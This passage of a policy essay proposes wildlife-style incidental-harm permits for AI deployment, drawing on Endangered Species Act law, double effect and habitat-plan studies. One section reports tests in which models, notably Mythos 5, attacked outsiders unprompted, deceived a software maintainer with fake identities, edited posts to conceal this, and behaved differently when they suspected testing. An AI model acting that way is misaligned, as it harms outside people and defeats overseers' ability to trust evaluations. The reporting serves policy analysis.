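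Their case for a narrower reading comes from Scalia. The other nine verbs in the definition, such as "hunt", "shoot" and "trap", describe things people do to particular animals, so "harm" should mean something similar. The Act also bans possessing or selling animals "taken" illegally, which makes little sense for an animal that starved after losing its habitat. And Congress expressly told federal agencies not to damage critical habitat, which suggests it would have said so if it had wanted to bind private landowners too.

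Opponents answer that the *Sweet Home* majority relied on the text, purpose and history of the Act, not just on deference to the agency. They add that Congress has since amended the Act without changing the definition of take. *Loper Bright* also left in force earlier decisions that relied on *Chevron*. The agencies reply that this protects an old regulation from challengers but does not force the government to keep it. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who voted with the majority in *Sweet Home*, wrote at the time that the agency remained free to narrow the regulation later.

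The permit itself is probably the hardest fact for the agencies to explain. If take always involves aiming at an animal, a permit for take that is not the purpose of an activity would cover very little. It would still cover some cases, as the fishing example shows, but the legislative history shows that Congress created the permit with the houses at San Bruno in mind. The agencies answer such arguments by quoting the Supreme Court's remark that legislative history "is not the law", and a court that looks only at the text could well agree with them about habitat. The memo is harder to defend, because the list also includes "kill" and "wound", and people can do both without meaning to.

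Nine conservation groups sued on the day of publication (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Seeks to Protect America’s Wildlife From Trump Administration*, 2026). On 1 October the Center and its allies asked to add the memo to their case (Center for Biological Diversity, *Legal Filing Challenges Trump Move to OK Killing of Endangered Wildlife*, 2026). A coalition of 21 attorneys general has sued separately. On 7 October the Justice Department asked judges in California and South Carolina to decide four cases quickly and without a trial (Fortozo, *DOJ defends rule rescinding ‘harm’ definition*, 2026). No ruling appears to have followed by early December. If the government loses, landowners who cleared habitat in the meantime may turn out to have needed a permit.

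### What AI developers need approval for

Nothing comparable to the ban on take applies to general-purpose AI models. The main laws and proposals in the United States and Europe impose duties on developers, but none requires them to get a public authority's approval before releasing such a model. They differ in what could stop a release.

| Instrument | Status | What could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
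| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the US House of Representatives | An emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Leaked in October 2026 | A court, if the government shows an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Officials used it to review models in summer 2026 | Only powers that existing statutes give the government |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No special power; fines for breaking the law's rules |
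| New York's RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 | No special power; fines for breaking the law's rules |
| EU AI Act | In force, with duties phased in | An order from the European Commission to restrict or withdraw a model |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte, is the most detailed of the American proposals. Six sponsors from both parties introduced it on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a page that tracks the bill. The House referred it to two committees, and LegiScan showed no further action by early September. It does not appear to have passed since, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it has not become law when this Congress ends in early January.

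One clause of the bill works like a registration requirement, though it looks like a ban with a permit attached. A large developer, meaning one with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years, "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement contains only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the clause gives the government no power to reject it on the grounds that the model is dangerous.

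Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the day they release it, including any assessment of catastrophic risk made under their own safety framework. The largest developers must hire a government-licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months on whether the company's precautions are adequate. Under the bill's standard, a model's expected benefits should outweigh its catastrophic risk. If the verifier finds a weakness, it recommends a correction, and the company has 14 days to describe its response. The bill does not itself require the company to accept the recommendation, although regulations issued under the bill could.

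The government's strongest power applies later, if the Secretary of Commerce finds that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use, and the order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. In Biber and Ruhl's terms for general permits, frontier AI would be permitted until prohibited.

These powers also concern much larger harms than a permit for incidental harm would cover. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. In its application, Fernhill, the invented company from the previous section, declared fraud that would cost the victims $30 million a year. Those losses would come from thousands of separate incidents, so the emergency power would not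 apply.

Anthropic's draft would give the government less power. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that, under the draft, officials could block a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer would therefore have the right to release its model unless the government made that case, whereas under a permit system the developer must first show that the release should be allowed.

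Critics describe the June 2026 executive order as de facto licensing. An executive order instructs federal agencies, but it cannot make it illegal for a private company to release a product unless a statute gives the president that power. A developer may still hold back a model because it wants government contracts or fears retaliation. These pressures can delay a release quite effectively, but they are a poor basis for a permit because the developer gets no written conditions or legal protection in return, and the next president can revoke the order.

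The two state laws are mainly about transparency. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework, publish a report when they release a model, and tell the state about serious incidents. New York's legislature originally went further, passing a bill in June 2025 that would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill had no permit process, and developers would have had to judge for themselves what was unreasonable. The legislature and governor later agreed on a version that dropped the ban and followed California's approach.

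The European Union's AI Act forbids companies to sell "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants, until they have completed a conformity assessment, although in most categories the company carries out the assessment itself. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents, but they do not need approval. The Act has a true ban-and-permit rule for police use of live facial recognition in public places. It forbids this use with narrow exceptions, and an officer who wants to use an exception normally needs advance authorisation from a judge or an independent authority.

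### Could liability do the job?

Even though developers need no permit, people injured by an AI model can sue its developer for negligence or for selling a defective product, though courts are still working out how these doctrines apply to AI. One could therefore object that a ban and a permit are unnecessary, because developers who have to pay for the harm they cause will want to prevent it, and they know more than any agency about how to do so cheaply.

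The economist Steven Shavell analysed this choice in a 1984 article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*. Liability is preferable when companies understand their risks better than regulators do, and it saves administrative costs because courts get involved only after somebody is hurt. Regulation is preferable when companies could not pay for all the harm they might cause, or when they would often escape being sued. All four considerations apply to frontier AI to some degree, so the better choice depends on the kind of harm.

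For scattered harms like fraud, the main problem is that the developer can escape being sued. Victims may never learn that the swindler used an AI model, let alone which one, and few people will sue a large company over $5,000. Suppose that one in a hundred of Fernhill's fraud victims would win full compensation in court. Without safeguards, there are 15,000 victims a year, and Fernhill expects to pay $750,000. With safeguards, there are 6,000, and it expects to pay $300,000. The safeguards prevent $45 million of losses but save Fernhill only $450,000, so liability alone would not give it a reason to spend more than that on them.

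Courts could in theory correct this by multiplying damages by a hundred. But each successful claim would then be worth $500,000, which would attract both good and doubtful claims. Nobody knows the right multiplier, either. A permit relies less on individual victims, because the agency can act on an auditor's estimate of the total harm even if most victims never find out they were harmed.

A catastrophe can cause more harm than the company responsible can pay for. A company with $10 billion of assets loses the same amount in a $10 billion disaster as in a $500 billion one, so liability gives it no extra reason to avoid the larger disaster. Compulsory insurance would help up to the limit of the policy.

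Liability can also discourage companies from finding out how much harm they cause. An internal forecast that 6,000 people would be defrauded might be a victim's strongest evidence in court, so a company's lawyers might advise against producing one. Under a permit system, the company must produce the forecast before it can do business.

A compromise would keep liability as the only baseline and make the permit voluntary, with protection from lawsuits as the reward. This would suit a company that expected to lose a lot in court. Fraud alone would not give Fernhill a reason to apply, because Fernhill would have to set aside $30 million a year for compensation to avoid $300,000 in expected damages. In general, the harder it was for a company's victims to sue, the less reason the company would have to apply.

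Liability is still worth keeping alongside a permit because it can cover harms that nobody predicted, but it works badly as the only reason to apply for a permit.

### Bans that could support an AI permit

The simplest foundation would be a statute making it illegal to deploy a covered model without a permit. The ban on take prohibits a result rather than an activity, so a landowner who thinks no animals will die can skip the wildlife permit, and one who knows some will die can skip it too and hope that nobody finds the dead animals. Developers would be less able to take such risks under a ban on deployment, because regulators can detect a public release far more easily than a dead bat. A model that a company used only internally would be harder to detect.

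Copying the ban on take more literally would not work, because a law that forbade AI developers to cause any harm to anyone would make every widely used model illegal. A law against deliberately using AI to hurt people would be too narrow. It would apply to a swindler who used a model but not to the model's developer, who would therefore not need a permit. The ban has to cover harm that the developer foresees but does not intend, which is what the Nesvik memo removed from the ban on take.

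The FRONTIER Act's disclosure clause would be the easiest existing proposal to adapt. Congress could turn the filing into an application, require it to declare harms and mitigation, and let the government refuse it. Congress would also have to raise the penalty, because a company that ignored the clause for a year would owe $3.65 million at $10,000 a day, whereas Fernhill's permit would tie up $52.5 million a year. The bill allows the Attorney General to seek court orders enforcing its rules, and an order to stop deploying the model would be a much stronger threat than the fine. In Europe, legislators could extend the existing assessment requirement to general-purpose models and have a public body carry out the assessment.

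The emergency powers in these laws and bills would give most developers no reason to apply for permission in advance, because they would cover only a few models, and only after the government had found a serious danger.

The reversal of the harm rule also suggests how legislators should write the ban. For half a century, most of the demand for wildlife permits came from an agency's definition of the word "harm", and a later administration withdrew that definition without a vote in Congress. An AI statute should specify that the ban covers unintended harm and which models it applies to, rather than leave those definitions to an agency. It could also let outsiders sue developers that deploy without a permit, so that the ban would keep some force even if the government stopped enforcing it.

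## Which harms a permit could cover

If deploying an AI model required a permit, the agency would have to consider all of a new model's effects, but it could sensibly set allowances for only some of them. A wildlife permit covers only incidental harm. Some of the harms people fear from AI are not incidental, and others are incidental but very hard to count or undo.

### What "incidental" means in law

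Under the U.S. Code, the wildlife agencies may permit take that is "incidental to, and not the purpose of" an otherwise lawful activity. Take can be incidental in this legal sense even when it is expected. A separate law covers whales, seals and other marine mammals and has its own permits for incidental take. Under the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 216.103 Definitions*, incidental takings include those that are "infrequent, unavoidable or accidental", and they need not be unexpected.

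An applicant for a permit under the Endangered Species Act must expect the harm, which the Act calls "take". The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service and National Marine Fisheries Service instruct staff in their handbook to recommend a permit where take is "reasonably certain" to occur, and to avoid processing applications submitted purely "as insurance". This bar is fairly low, because the agencies need only a rational basis for concluding that a protected animal is present, that the project will expose it to something like noise or digging, and that its reaction will amount to take.

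These rules suggest defining an AI harm as incidental if it results from a lawful activity, the company can foresee it with reasonable certainty, and the company neither wants the harm nor uses it to achieve its goals. The company has to foresee roughly how many people it will harm, but not which ones. For example, the owner of the Green River wind farm expects it to kill four bats a year but can't predict which bats.

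Intended harm is different because somebody wants or needs it. A logger who fells a tree to get rid of the bats in it intends their deaths. The law permits some intended take, such as catching animals for research, but requires a different kind of permit. That permit is stricter than one for incidental take in one respect. Congress required the agency to find that it will not disadvantage the species.

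Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. Suppose a wind company skips maintenance, and a turbine catches fire and burns down a roost. The company did not want the deaths, but it had not declared them, and ordinary care would have prevented them. A permit should not excuse this, because the applicant has promised to minimize the harm. A permit can, however, cover accidents that happen at a predictable rate despite good care.

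A third party may also cause harm. NOAA Fisheries requires the activities in a plan to be under the applicant's direct control. That control covers employees, contractors and, if a county holds the permit, the builders it regulates, but not a trespassing poacher.

Finally, harm is strictly unavoidable if preventing it would require giving up the activity. Most incidental harm is not like this. Green River could probably save most of the bats by stopping its turbines every night that bats fly, but the law requires only what is practicable. The permit therefore covers some deaths that the company could have paid to prevent, and much of the negotiation is about how much it should pay.

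### Double effect

The legal rule resembles the doctrine of double effect in moral philosophy, which philosophers usually credit to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. The doctrine holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates this with two bombers. One kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve, and the other attacks a military target knowing that the same number of civilians will die. Many people think only the second attack could be permissible.

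The traditional doctrine has four conditions:

1. The act is good in itself, or at least neutral.
2. The person does not intend the bad effect.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

Many philosophers would add a duty to minimize the harm and look for less harmful alternatives. Michael Walzer, for example, argued that people who cause foreseen harm must accept some extra risk or give up some benefit to reduce it.

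The wildlife permit has most of these conditions, including the duty to minimize harm and consider alternatives. It lacks the fourth, proportionality, because the agency does not judge whether a project is worth building.

That gap would matter more in a permit for harming people. A harm is not acceptable just because nobody intended it. For example, a doctor who wants only to relieve the pain of kidney stones still may not give the patient a lethal dose of morphine. An AI statute should therefore also require the agency to find that the benefits of a release justify its declared harms. Drug regulators already make a similar judgement.

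The doctrine also has a well-known weakness, which philosophers call the problem of closeness. Some harms are so close to the means that it is hard to say whether the person intended them. Warren Quinn proposed asking instead whether someone deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement serves a purpose, and whether that involvement harms them. If both are true, the act needs a larger benefit to justify it, even if the harm itself is useless to the person who causes it.

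In practice, regulators might also misjudge which harms are intended. The philosopher Joshua Knobe found in experiments that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. An official who disliked a company might therefore classify its side effects as intended, and one who admired it might do the opposite. As a safeguard, regulators could ask whether the company's plan would still work if the harm did not happen. Green River would be better off if all the bats survived, because it could stop paying to compensate for their deaths.

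### Four questions about each harm

The permit's clauses work only for incidental harms that have certain other properties. The harm must be foreseeable for a developer to declare it, and at least roughly countable for an agency to compare it with an allowance. It must also be bounded, meaning that there is a credible worst case, for the developer to set aside enough money. Compensation means most when the harm is reversible. Five possible harms from AI differ widely on these four properties.

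| Harm | Foreseeable? | Countable? | Bounded? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot worsens some users' mental crises | Yes, in total | Roughly, by comparing groups of users | Yes, by the number of users in crisis | Sometimes, but not deaths |
| Criminals use a model for fraud or hacking | Yes | Fraud roughly, hacking poorly | Fraud mostly, hacking no | Money yes, stolen secrets no |
| People lose their jobs | Yes, but not how many | For the whole economy, hardly for one model | Not by anything one developer controls | Often, but slowly |
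| A model attacks outsiders unprompted | Partly, since 2026 | Only where complete logs exist | Only by what the model can reach | Sometimes |
| Catastrophe | Only as a possibility | No | No | No |

### Users in a mental crisis

Some people turn to chatbots when they are suicidal, manic or delusional, and a bad reply can make things worse. Developers can foresee this harm, and OpenAI has published estimates of how many of its users show signs of a crisis.

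It is harder to tell how many users in crisis the chatbot harms, because many would have got worse anyway. Suppose 10,000 users have a crisis in some month and 2,000 deteriorate, whereas 1,900 would have deteriorated without the chatbot. The net harm is 100 people, but the chatbot may have harmed 300 people and helped 200 others. A wildlife agency could reasonably use the net figure, since a population gains as much from one animal saved as it loses from one killed. But the 300 people still have grounds for complaint even if the chatbot helped 200 others, so an AI permit should count all 300.

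Whether the harm is incidental depends partly on how the company designs its product. A more flattering version of the chatbot might keep people talking for longer and also confirm more delusions. The company would not want anyone to become deluded, but it would want users to become attached, and the attachment would cause the harm. This is close to what Quinn had in mind. A permit could reasonably cover the crises that remain after the company has designed the chatbot for its users' welfare, but not the extra ones it causes by making the chatbot harder to stop using.

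### Fraud and hacking

A swindler who uses a model to write scams intends the harm, while the developer only foresees it. The permit could not authorise the fraud, which would remain a crime. It would cover only the developer's release of a tool that it knew some people would misuse.

Covering misuse goes further than the wildlife permit, which would not cover a poacher. The extension makes sense where a developer has real influence over misuse. Fernhill, the invented developer of Wren, runs the model on its own servers, so it can see suspicious requests and refuse them. A developer that publishes its model's weights loses most of this influence on release, so it would be asking for permission to cause harm that it could not measure or reduce afterwards.

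Fraud is also a better fit than hacking. If Fernhill has underestimated its fraud victims by a factor of ten, their losses come to $300 million a year instead of $30 million, which is terrible but still an amount a large company could pay. Hacking losses can be far more uneven. If 999 break-ins cost $10,000 each and one costs $10 billion, the average is about $10 million, which is far from the cost of any of them. An allowance based on that average would be far too large in almost every year and far too small in the year of the big attack. So a permit could cover fraud and perhaps petty hacking, but a separate safety test should cover help with attacks on hospitals or power grids.

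### Lost jobs

Job losses look incidental from the developer's side, but often not from the customer's. A company that buys a model to replace its call-centre staff saves money by no longer paying them, so the job losses are the means of saving. The company might answer that it would be glad if everyone it dismissed found better work the next day. Philosophers have not settled whether this answer is good enough. A developer that advertises its model as a replacement for staff is in much the same position as its customer.

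There are also practical reasons to leave job losses out. Replacing workers with machines is generally legal, so there is no ban for the permit to lift. Job losses are hard to trace to a particular model, because employers use several models and dismiss people for other reasons too. And minimizing the harm would often mean making the product less useful, whereas a wind farm can spare bats and lose only a little electricity, because killing bats plays no part in generating it. Unemployment insurance, retraining and taxes can help people who lose their jobs without anyone having to identify the model responsible.

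### A model that misbehaves

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, was testing how well several models could hack by having them look for a protected piece of data in a simulated network. The testers had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and given the models internet access. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs. In ten of them, models took actions against real people and organisations outside the test. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. These 17 came from nine of the model's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

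In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm. The model deceived people to complete its task, though nobody had told it to.

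The attack on the volunteer programmer was a side effect for Anthropic, which did not want its model to do this. But if a model can have intentions at all, the deception was a means for the model, because the fake identities were there to get the code accepted. Double effect would then count against the deception. The permit's "direct control" rule does not help much either. Even if a model is comparable to an employee, whose work a permit can cover, a wind company's permit does not allow its engineers to commit fraud on its behalf.

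The behaviour was hard to foresee at the time. UK AISI had not expected actions this extensive or severe. In tests reported before the incident, Anthropic had rated Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of its earlier model Opus 4.8. Afterwards, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, against 8% for Opus 4.8. The gap may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because Opus 4.8 often ran out of room to work before it finished.

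Once testers know what to look for, they can measure some of this before release. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (Järviniemi et al., 2026) describes tests of an OpenAI model before its public launch. The model attacked more often than the company's previous models, at a rate of 32% compared with 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it described its simulated surroundings as fake in 89% of runs, so it might behave differently on the real internet. The newest Anthropic models attacked in 1% of runs or fewer, but they suspected much more often that their behaviour was being tested, so a developer could honestly declare a low rate that held only in tests.

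The same team also took the original Mythos 5 run just before the attack and edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. With 16 such edits, the model usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every run. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A written instruction would therefore be a weak mitigation for a developer to promise, and the model's answers to a questionnaire would be weak evidence in a permit application.

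A developer with complete logs can count incidents, but it takes a lot of work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems during tests. A first search of about 141,000 records found three of them. The company found the fourth in records that the search had missed, then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious. All of these records came from Anthropic's own testing and training, but a developer may know much less about what its model does inside a customer's network.

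A permit could still cover an agent's ordinary mistakes, such as deleting the wrong file or sending a customer's email to the wrong person. It should allow no attacks on outsiders, and an attack should count as a breach even if it fails. An allowance of, say, 20 attempted break-ins a year would authorise a company to use an agent for something its staff could not lawfully do.

The incident also happened during testing, so a permit required only for public release would have come too late. Wildlife law has a separate permit for researchers, and dangerous tests of AI models may need a separate permit too.

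### The survival limit and its stricter cousin

Even a harm that suits a permit needs a cap. For wildlife, this is the survival limit, which depends more on the state of the species than on the number of deaths. Killing 120 bats may make no difference to a species with a million members but may doom one with a thousand. Recovery counts as well as survival, so a project could fail the test by preventing a rare species from recovering.

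Regulators judge harm to a species as a whole, so it does not matter which animals die, or how, as long as others can replace them.

The main test for marine mammals is "negligible impact". The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Supplemental Informational Report 4* (2020) connects this test with amendments that Congress passed in 1981, a year before it created the incidental take permit. The agency must conclude that the activity is not reasonably likely to harm a species or stock (a local group that breeds together) by changing how many young animals join it or how many animals survive each year. This test is stricter than the survival limit because it protects each stock, so a healthy population in Alaska cannot make up for a ruined one in California. It also rules out harmful effects on yearly births and deaths that might be too small to threaten the species' survival.

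The take must also involve only "small numbers" of animals, which the Code of Federal Regulations defines as a portion of the stock whose taking would have a negligible impact. By that definition, disturbing 30,000 seals out of 100,000 would affect a small number if none of them died or had fewer pups. The small-numbers test therefore adds nothing to the negligible-impact test. Legislators writing AI permit rules could easily repeat this mistake by capping the number of victims and then defining the cap as whatever number causes acceptable harm.

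Two other features of the marine rules are worth copying. First, the limit can continue to apply after approval. Under a rule for work with explosives in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), authorised take became unlawful if the agency later found that its impact was more than negligible. Second, the rules account for who bears the harm as well as the total. They define an "unmitigable adverse impact" on people who hunt marine mammals for subsistence, such as driving the animals away from hunting areas, which can put even a healthy stock out of reach of a village that depends on it.

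### What an AI limit would protect

A limit based only on the survival of the population would protect almost nobody. It would allow a product that killed 100,000 Americans a year, because those deaths would not appreciably reduce the American population's chance of survival. People have rights as individuals, and the birth of one child does not make up for the death of another.

One alternative is to limit the risk to each person. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has long treated a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of death as roughly the most an industrial activity may impose on a member of the public. An AI statute could set similar limits for death, serious injury and large financial loss. These limits would have to apply to the people most at risk, not just to the average user. Fernhill expects Wren's medical advice to put 400 of its 50 million users in hospital each year, or 1 in 125,000.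 But if 300 of those 400 came from a group of 30,000 people who used Wren to manage a serious illness, their risk would be 1 in 100.

Something like the survival limit does make sense for institutions and systems that many people share. Open-source software depends on volunteers who read code sent by strangers, and in the UK AISI incident one of those volunteers was the main barrier to the attack. If models flooded such projects with malicious code, enough volunteers might quit that the system stopped working, even if no single submission did much damage. Elections, courts and payment systems could fail in a similar way. An agency could ask whether each of these systems can absorb a given amount of harm and recover, which is nearly the same question a wildlife biologist asks.

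Some people will object to any permit that allows a company to injure a known number of strangers. The fraud victims counted in Fernhill's allowance never agreed to be part of it and, unlike bats killed by a wind farm, they can say so. This is a serious objection, but governments already allow activities that they know will kill people, such as driving, which kills tens of thousands of Americans a year. Most people accept those deaths, probably because they also use the roads and share the risk, and because an injured person can sue a careless driver. Fernhill's fraud victims may get no benefit from Wren, so they have stronger grounds to object than most road users. A permit should at least leave them free to sue and protect the company only from action by the regulator.

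### How small risks add up

An agency that examines one application at a time can approve many small harms that add up to a large one. Twenty projects that each kill 0.5% of a species may all look harmless, but together they kill 10%. The marine mammal test partly addresses this problem because the agency must consider the total taking by an activity over the whole period. The agency could still miss the combined effect of several different activities.

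Small probabilities of disaster add up over many approvals. Suppose that an agency approves 20 frontier models a year, and that each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is about 2% in a single year (1 − 0.999²⁰) and about 18% over ten years and 200 approvals (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). Yet each approval would have looked reasonable to an official who thought that 99.9% was safe enough. To keep the ten-year risk at 1%, the agency would have to limit each model's risk to about 1 in 20,000.

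The 18% figure assumes that models fail independently. If they all shared a hidden flaw, so that either all 200 would cause a disaster or none would, the ten-year risk would stay at 1 in 1,000. The actual risk is probably between these two figures, since models do seem to share some faults. Six of the eight models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested, from two companies, sometimes tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders. But the risk per model may rise as models become more capable, in which case 18% would be too low.

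### Catastrophe

The main argument for keeping catastrophic risk out of the permit is that the permit works best for harm that builds up gradually. When harm arrives in many small pieces, the agency can watch the total rise and step in. A catastrophe might give no such warning, and the count would stay at zero until the day it passed every limit. By then, revoking the permit would be pointless, and the compensation fund would be far too small or, if the disaster had killed everyone, would have nobody to compensate.

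Wildlife law also supports this conclusion. A 1 in 1,000 chance of human extinction is not "reasonably certain", so a developer that sought a permit to cover it would be using the permit as insurance, which the wildlife agencies discourage. A survival limit exists to prevent outcomes like extinction, and it allows no exceptions, however much an applicant pays for habitat. An 18% chance of extinction would surely count as an "appreciable" reduction in humanity's chance of survival, even if a 0.1% chance seems too small to count.

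The reply is that every approval accepts some risk of catastrophe. No test can reduce the probability to zero, so an agency that approves a model after a separate safety test also accepts the remaining risk, perhaps without stating it. Refusing the model may not remove the risk either, if a less careful developer releases a similar one the next month. On this view, it is better to state the accepted probability, as the permit would require for fraud. Developers already do some of the assessment this would need. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed the risks from misaligned behaviour in a model called Claude Mythos Preview.

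The reply is right about disclosure. An agency cannot keep the ten-year risk below 1% unless somebody estimates each model's risk and adds up the estimates, however rough they are. But an allowance also permits a company to cause the declared harm and protects it legally if it does, and the company can get a larger allowance by offering more mitigation. None of that should apply to catastrophe. The agency should set a maximum probability for each model and for all models combined, refuse any application that would exceed either, and give the developer no protection if a catastrophe happens. If the agency approved Wren on these terms, Fernhill would have an allowance of 6,000 fraud victims a year but none for a catastrophe, although both sides would know that the chance of one was not zero.

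## Estimating the harm before approval

Fernhill, the invented developer, declared 6,000 fraud victims a year when it applied to release Wren. A real applicant would have to estimate that number, and both the allowance and the compensation fund would depend on it. Applicants for wildlife permits have had to produce similar estimates since 1982, and in the late 1990s a large group of biologists checked how well they were doing so.

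### The seminar study

The ecologist Peter Kareiva led the project, a joint graduate seminar at eight American universities in the autumn of 1997. It had 119 researchers, 106 of them students. The government kept no central collection of habitat conservation plans, so the team got 208 of the 225 existing plans from two environmental groups and recorded basic facts about each. More than 70 were very similar plans for one songbird species in one Texas county.

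The team then picked 43 plans to read closely, choosing them to cover a wide range of sizes, regions, dates and methods rather than at random. For each plan, the researchers read the permit, the agencies' reviews and the scientific literature that the applicant could have used. They answered 176 questions about the plan and 789 about each species they examined in it. Since one plan can cover several species, this gave them 97 cases, each covering one species in one plan. The work took about 16,000 hours in total, according to *The Scientific Foundations of Habitat Conservation Plans* (Harding, Crone and colleagues, 2001), a follow-up by members of the team.

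The questions followed the steps an applicant has to work through: how the species is doing now, how much take the project will cause, how that take will affect the species, how the applicant will mitigate it, and how anyone will check. The team applied a stricter standard than the law, which requires only the best available data, so a lawful plan could fail because the necessary data did not exist. The team sent its database to the Fish and Wildlife Service and made all but 39 of the 4,367 corrections the Service asked for, though the Service did not endorse the conclusions.

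Harding and colleagues found that plans quantified the take in 56% of the 97 cases where a project might take a listed species. Only 23 of those cases, about a quarter, had both a figure for the take and an adequate assessment of how the loss would affect the species. Of the plans themselves, 40% quantified the take for every species the team examined, 18% for some and 42% for none.

When applicants did estimate what share of the local population they would take, they usually put it at 1% or less, or at 100%. These are probably the easiest cases to estimate. For example, a developer who plans to pave over all the habitat on a site doesn't need a sophisticated model to predict that no animals will be left there.

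The quality also fell from one step to the next. The researchers rated 64% of the assessments of a species' current status as sufficient or better, compared with 53% of the estimates of take and 35% of the assessments of impact. Errors carry forward because an applicant who doesn't know how many animals live on a site can hardly estimate how many will die, let alone whether the species can withstand the loss.

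### Why the numbers were missing

Evidence was missing more often because nobody had collected it than because applicants had ignored it. Harding and colleagues found that 60% of the plans included all the available information that the reviewers considered "starkly necessary". But scientists had measured how fast the population was growing or shrinking for fewer than 10% of the species. They knew the lifespan of 46% and the number of young an animal produces in its lifetime for 19%. For 42% of the species, the reviewers could not tell from the data and analysis in the plan how the predicted take might affect the population.

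Three-quarters of the plans also left out something that could have changed part of the assessment at least slightly. About a quarter failed to use available data on chance events, such as natural disasters and environmental swings, which can wipe out a population that looks safe in an average year. Kareiva's team also found that in 23% of cases the applicant had neglected information about cumulative effects that would have changed the assessment of impact. An applicant has little reason to look for this information, since it concerns the damage other people's projects do to the same species.

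Some animals are also harder to study than others. Impact assessments were poor for mammals, probably because many of them move around a lot and come out at night. An animal's biology seemed to affect the quality of assessments more than its popularity with the public did. Something similar is likely with AI. A developer can probably estimate how often its model gives wrong medical advice much better than how often criminals use it for phone scams, however much politicians care about fraud.

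More encouragingly, the plans from 1995 to 1997 were better than the earlier ones at every step. Plans also tended to be better when the applicant had consulted experts on the species. The statistical evidence for this was fairly weak, and Harding and colleagues point out that the link may exist because careful applicants are more likely to consult experts.

The San Bruno applicants had a two-year field study. Most later applicants had nothing like it, and the law did not require them to produce one. This qualifies the earlier argument that permits would force AI developers to produce new information. If the rules require only the best available data, an applicant with no data can say so and still get the permit.

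### Species that nobody had seen

In 2006, three researchers published a review of 22 multispecies plans that the Fish and Wildlife Service had approved in its western region between 1994 and 2004. Each plan covered between 8 and 161 species. The researchers first checked whether anyone had confirmed that the species lived in the area. On average, the plans contained no such confirmation for 41% of the species they covered. In a plan for an oil and gas project, it was missing for eight of nine species.

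The applicants most often explained that the species lived nearby or the habitat looked suitable. None said a survey would have cost too much. They had a good reason to include as many species as possible, because a plan can cover species not yet on the federal endangered list, which protects the permit holder if the government lists them later. Fewer than a fifth of the species in these plans were already listed.

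A permit that covers a species does no harm if the species is absent from the site, but it can if the species is present and nobody knows where. Suppose a plan allows building on the eastern half of a site and preserves the western half. If a rare lizard lives only in the east, the permit allows the developer to destroy the whole population, and the agency will have unknowingly approved it.

AI developers would have the same incentive to declare everything. A company could list 60 kinds of harm, from defamation to bad tax advice, with a small allowance for each and no evidence about any. This would look thorough and give the company wide legal protection, but the agency would learn very little from it. The agency could prevent this by covering a harm only if the applicant has evidence of how often it happens, but it would have to enforce that rule. The wildlife agencies' handbook advised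 against covering species when there were large gaps in the information, and the Service approved these plans anyway.

### What reading the plans cannot show

None of these reviews compared the predicted harm with the harm that followed. Reviewers who only read documents can tell whether an estimate is missing or unsupported, but not whether it is wrong. An applicant who carefully estimated 40 deaths and then killed 400 animals would get better marks than one who gave no estimate and killed three.

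Kareiva's team chose not to judge whether the plans were working. Most were only a few years old, and few of the 43 included monitoring that could have answered the question. Applicants may also have known things that they did not write down. The plans date from the 1980s and 1990s, before the agencies asked for explicit biological goals in their 2000 policy. The findings are good evidence that many applicants got permits without properly stating the harm, but they don't show how accurate the applicants' estimates were, which matters at least as much for an AI permit.

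### Take is not impact

Kareiva's team thought that many applicants had confused take with impact. Take is the number of animals a project removes, and impact is what their removal does to the species, which depends partly on the size of its population. Yet the proportion of the population a project would affect could be worked out from the available information for only a third of the species.

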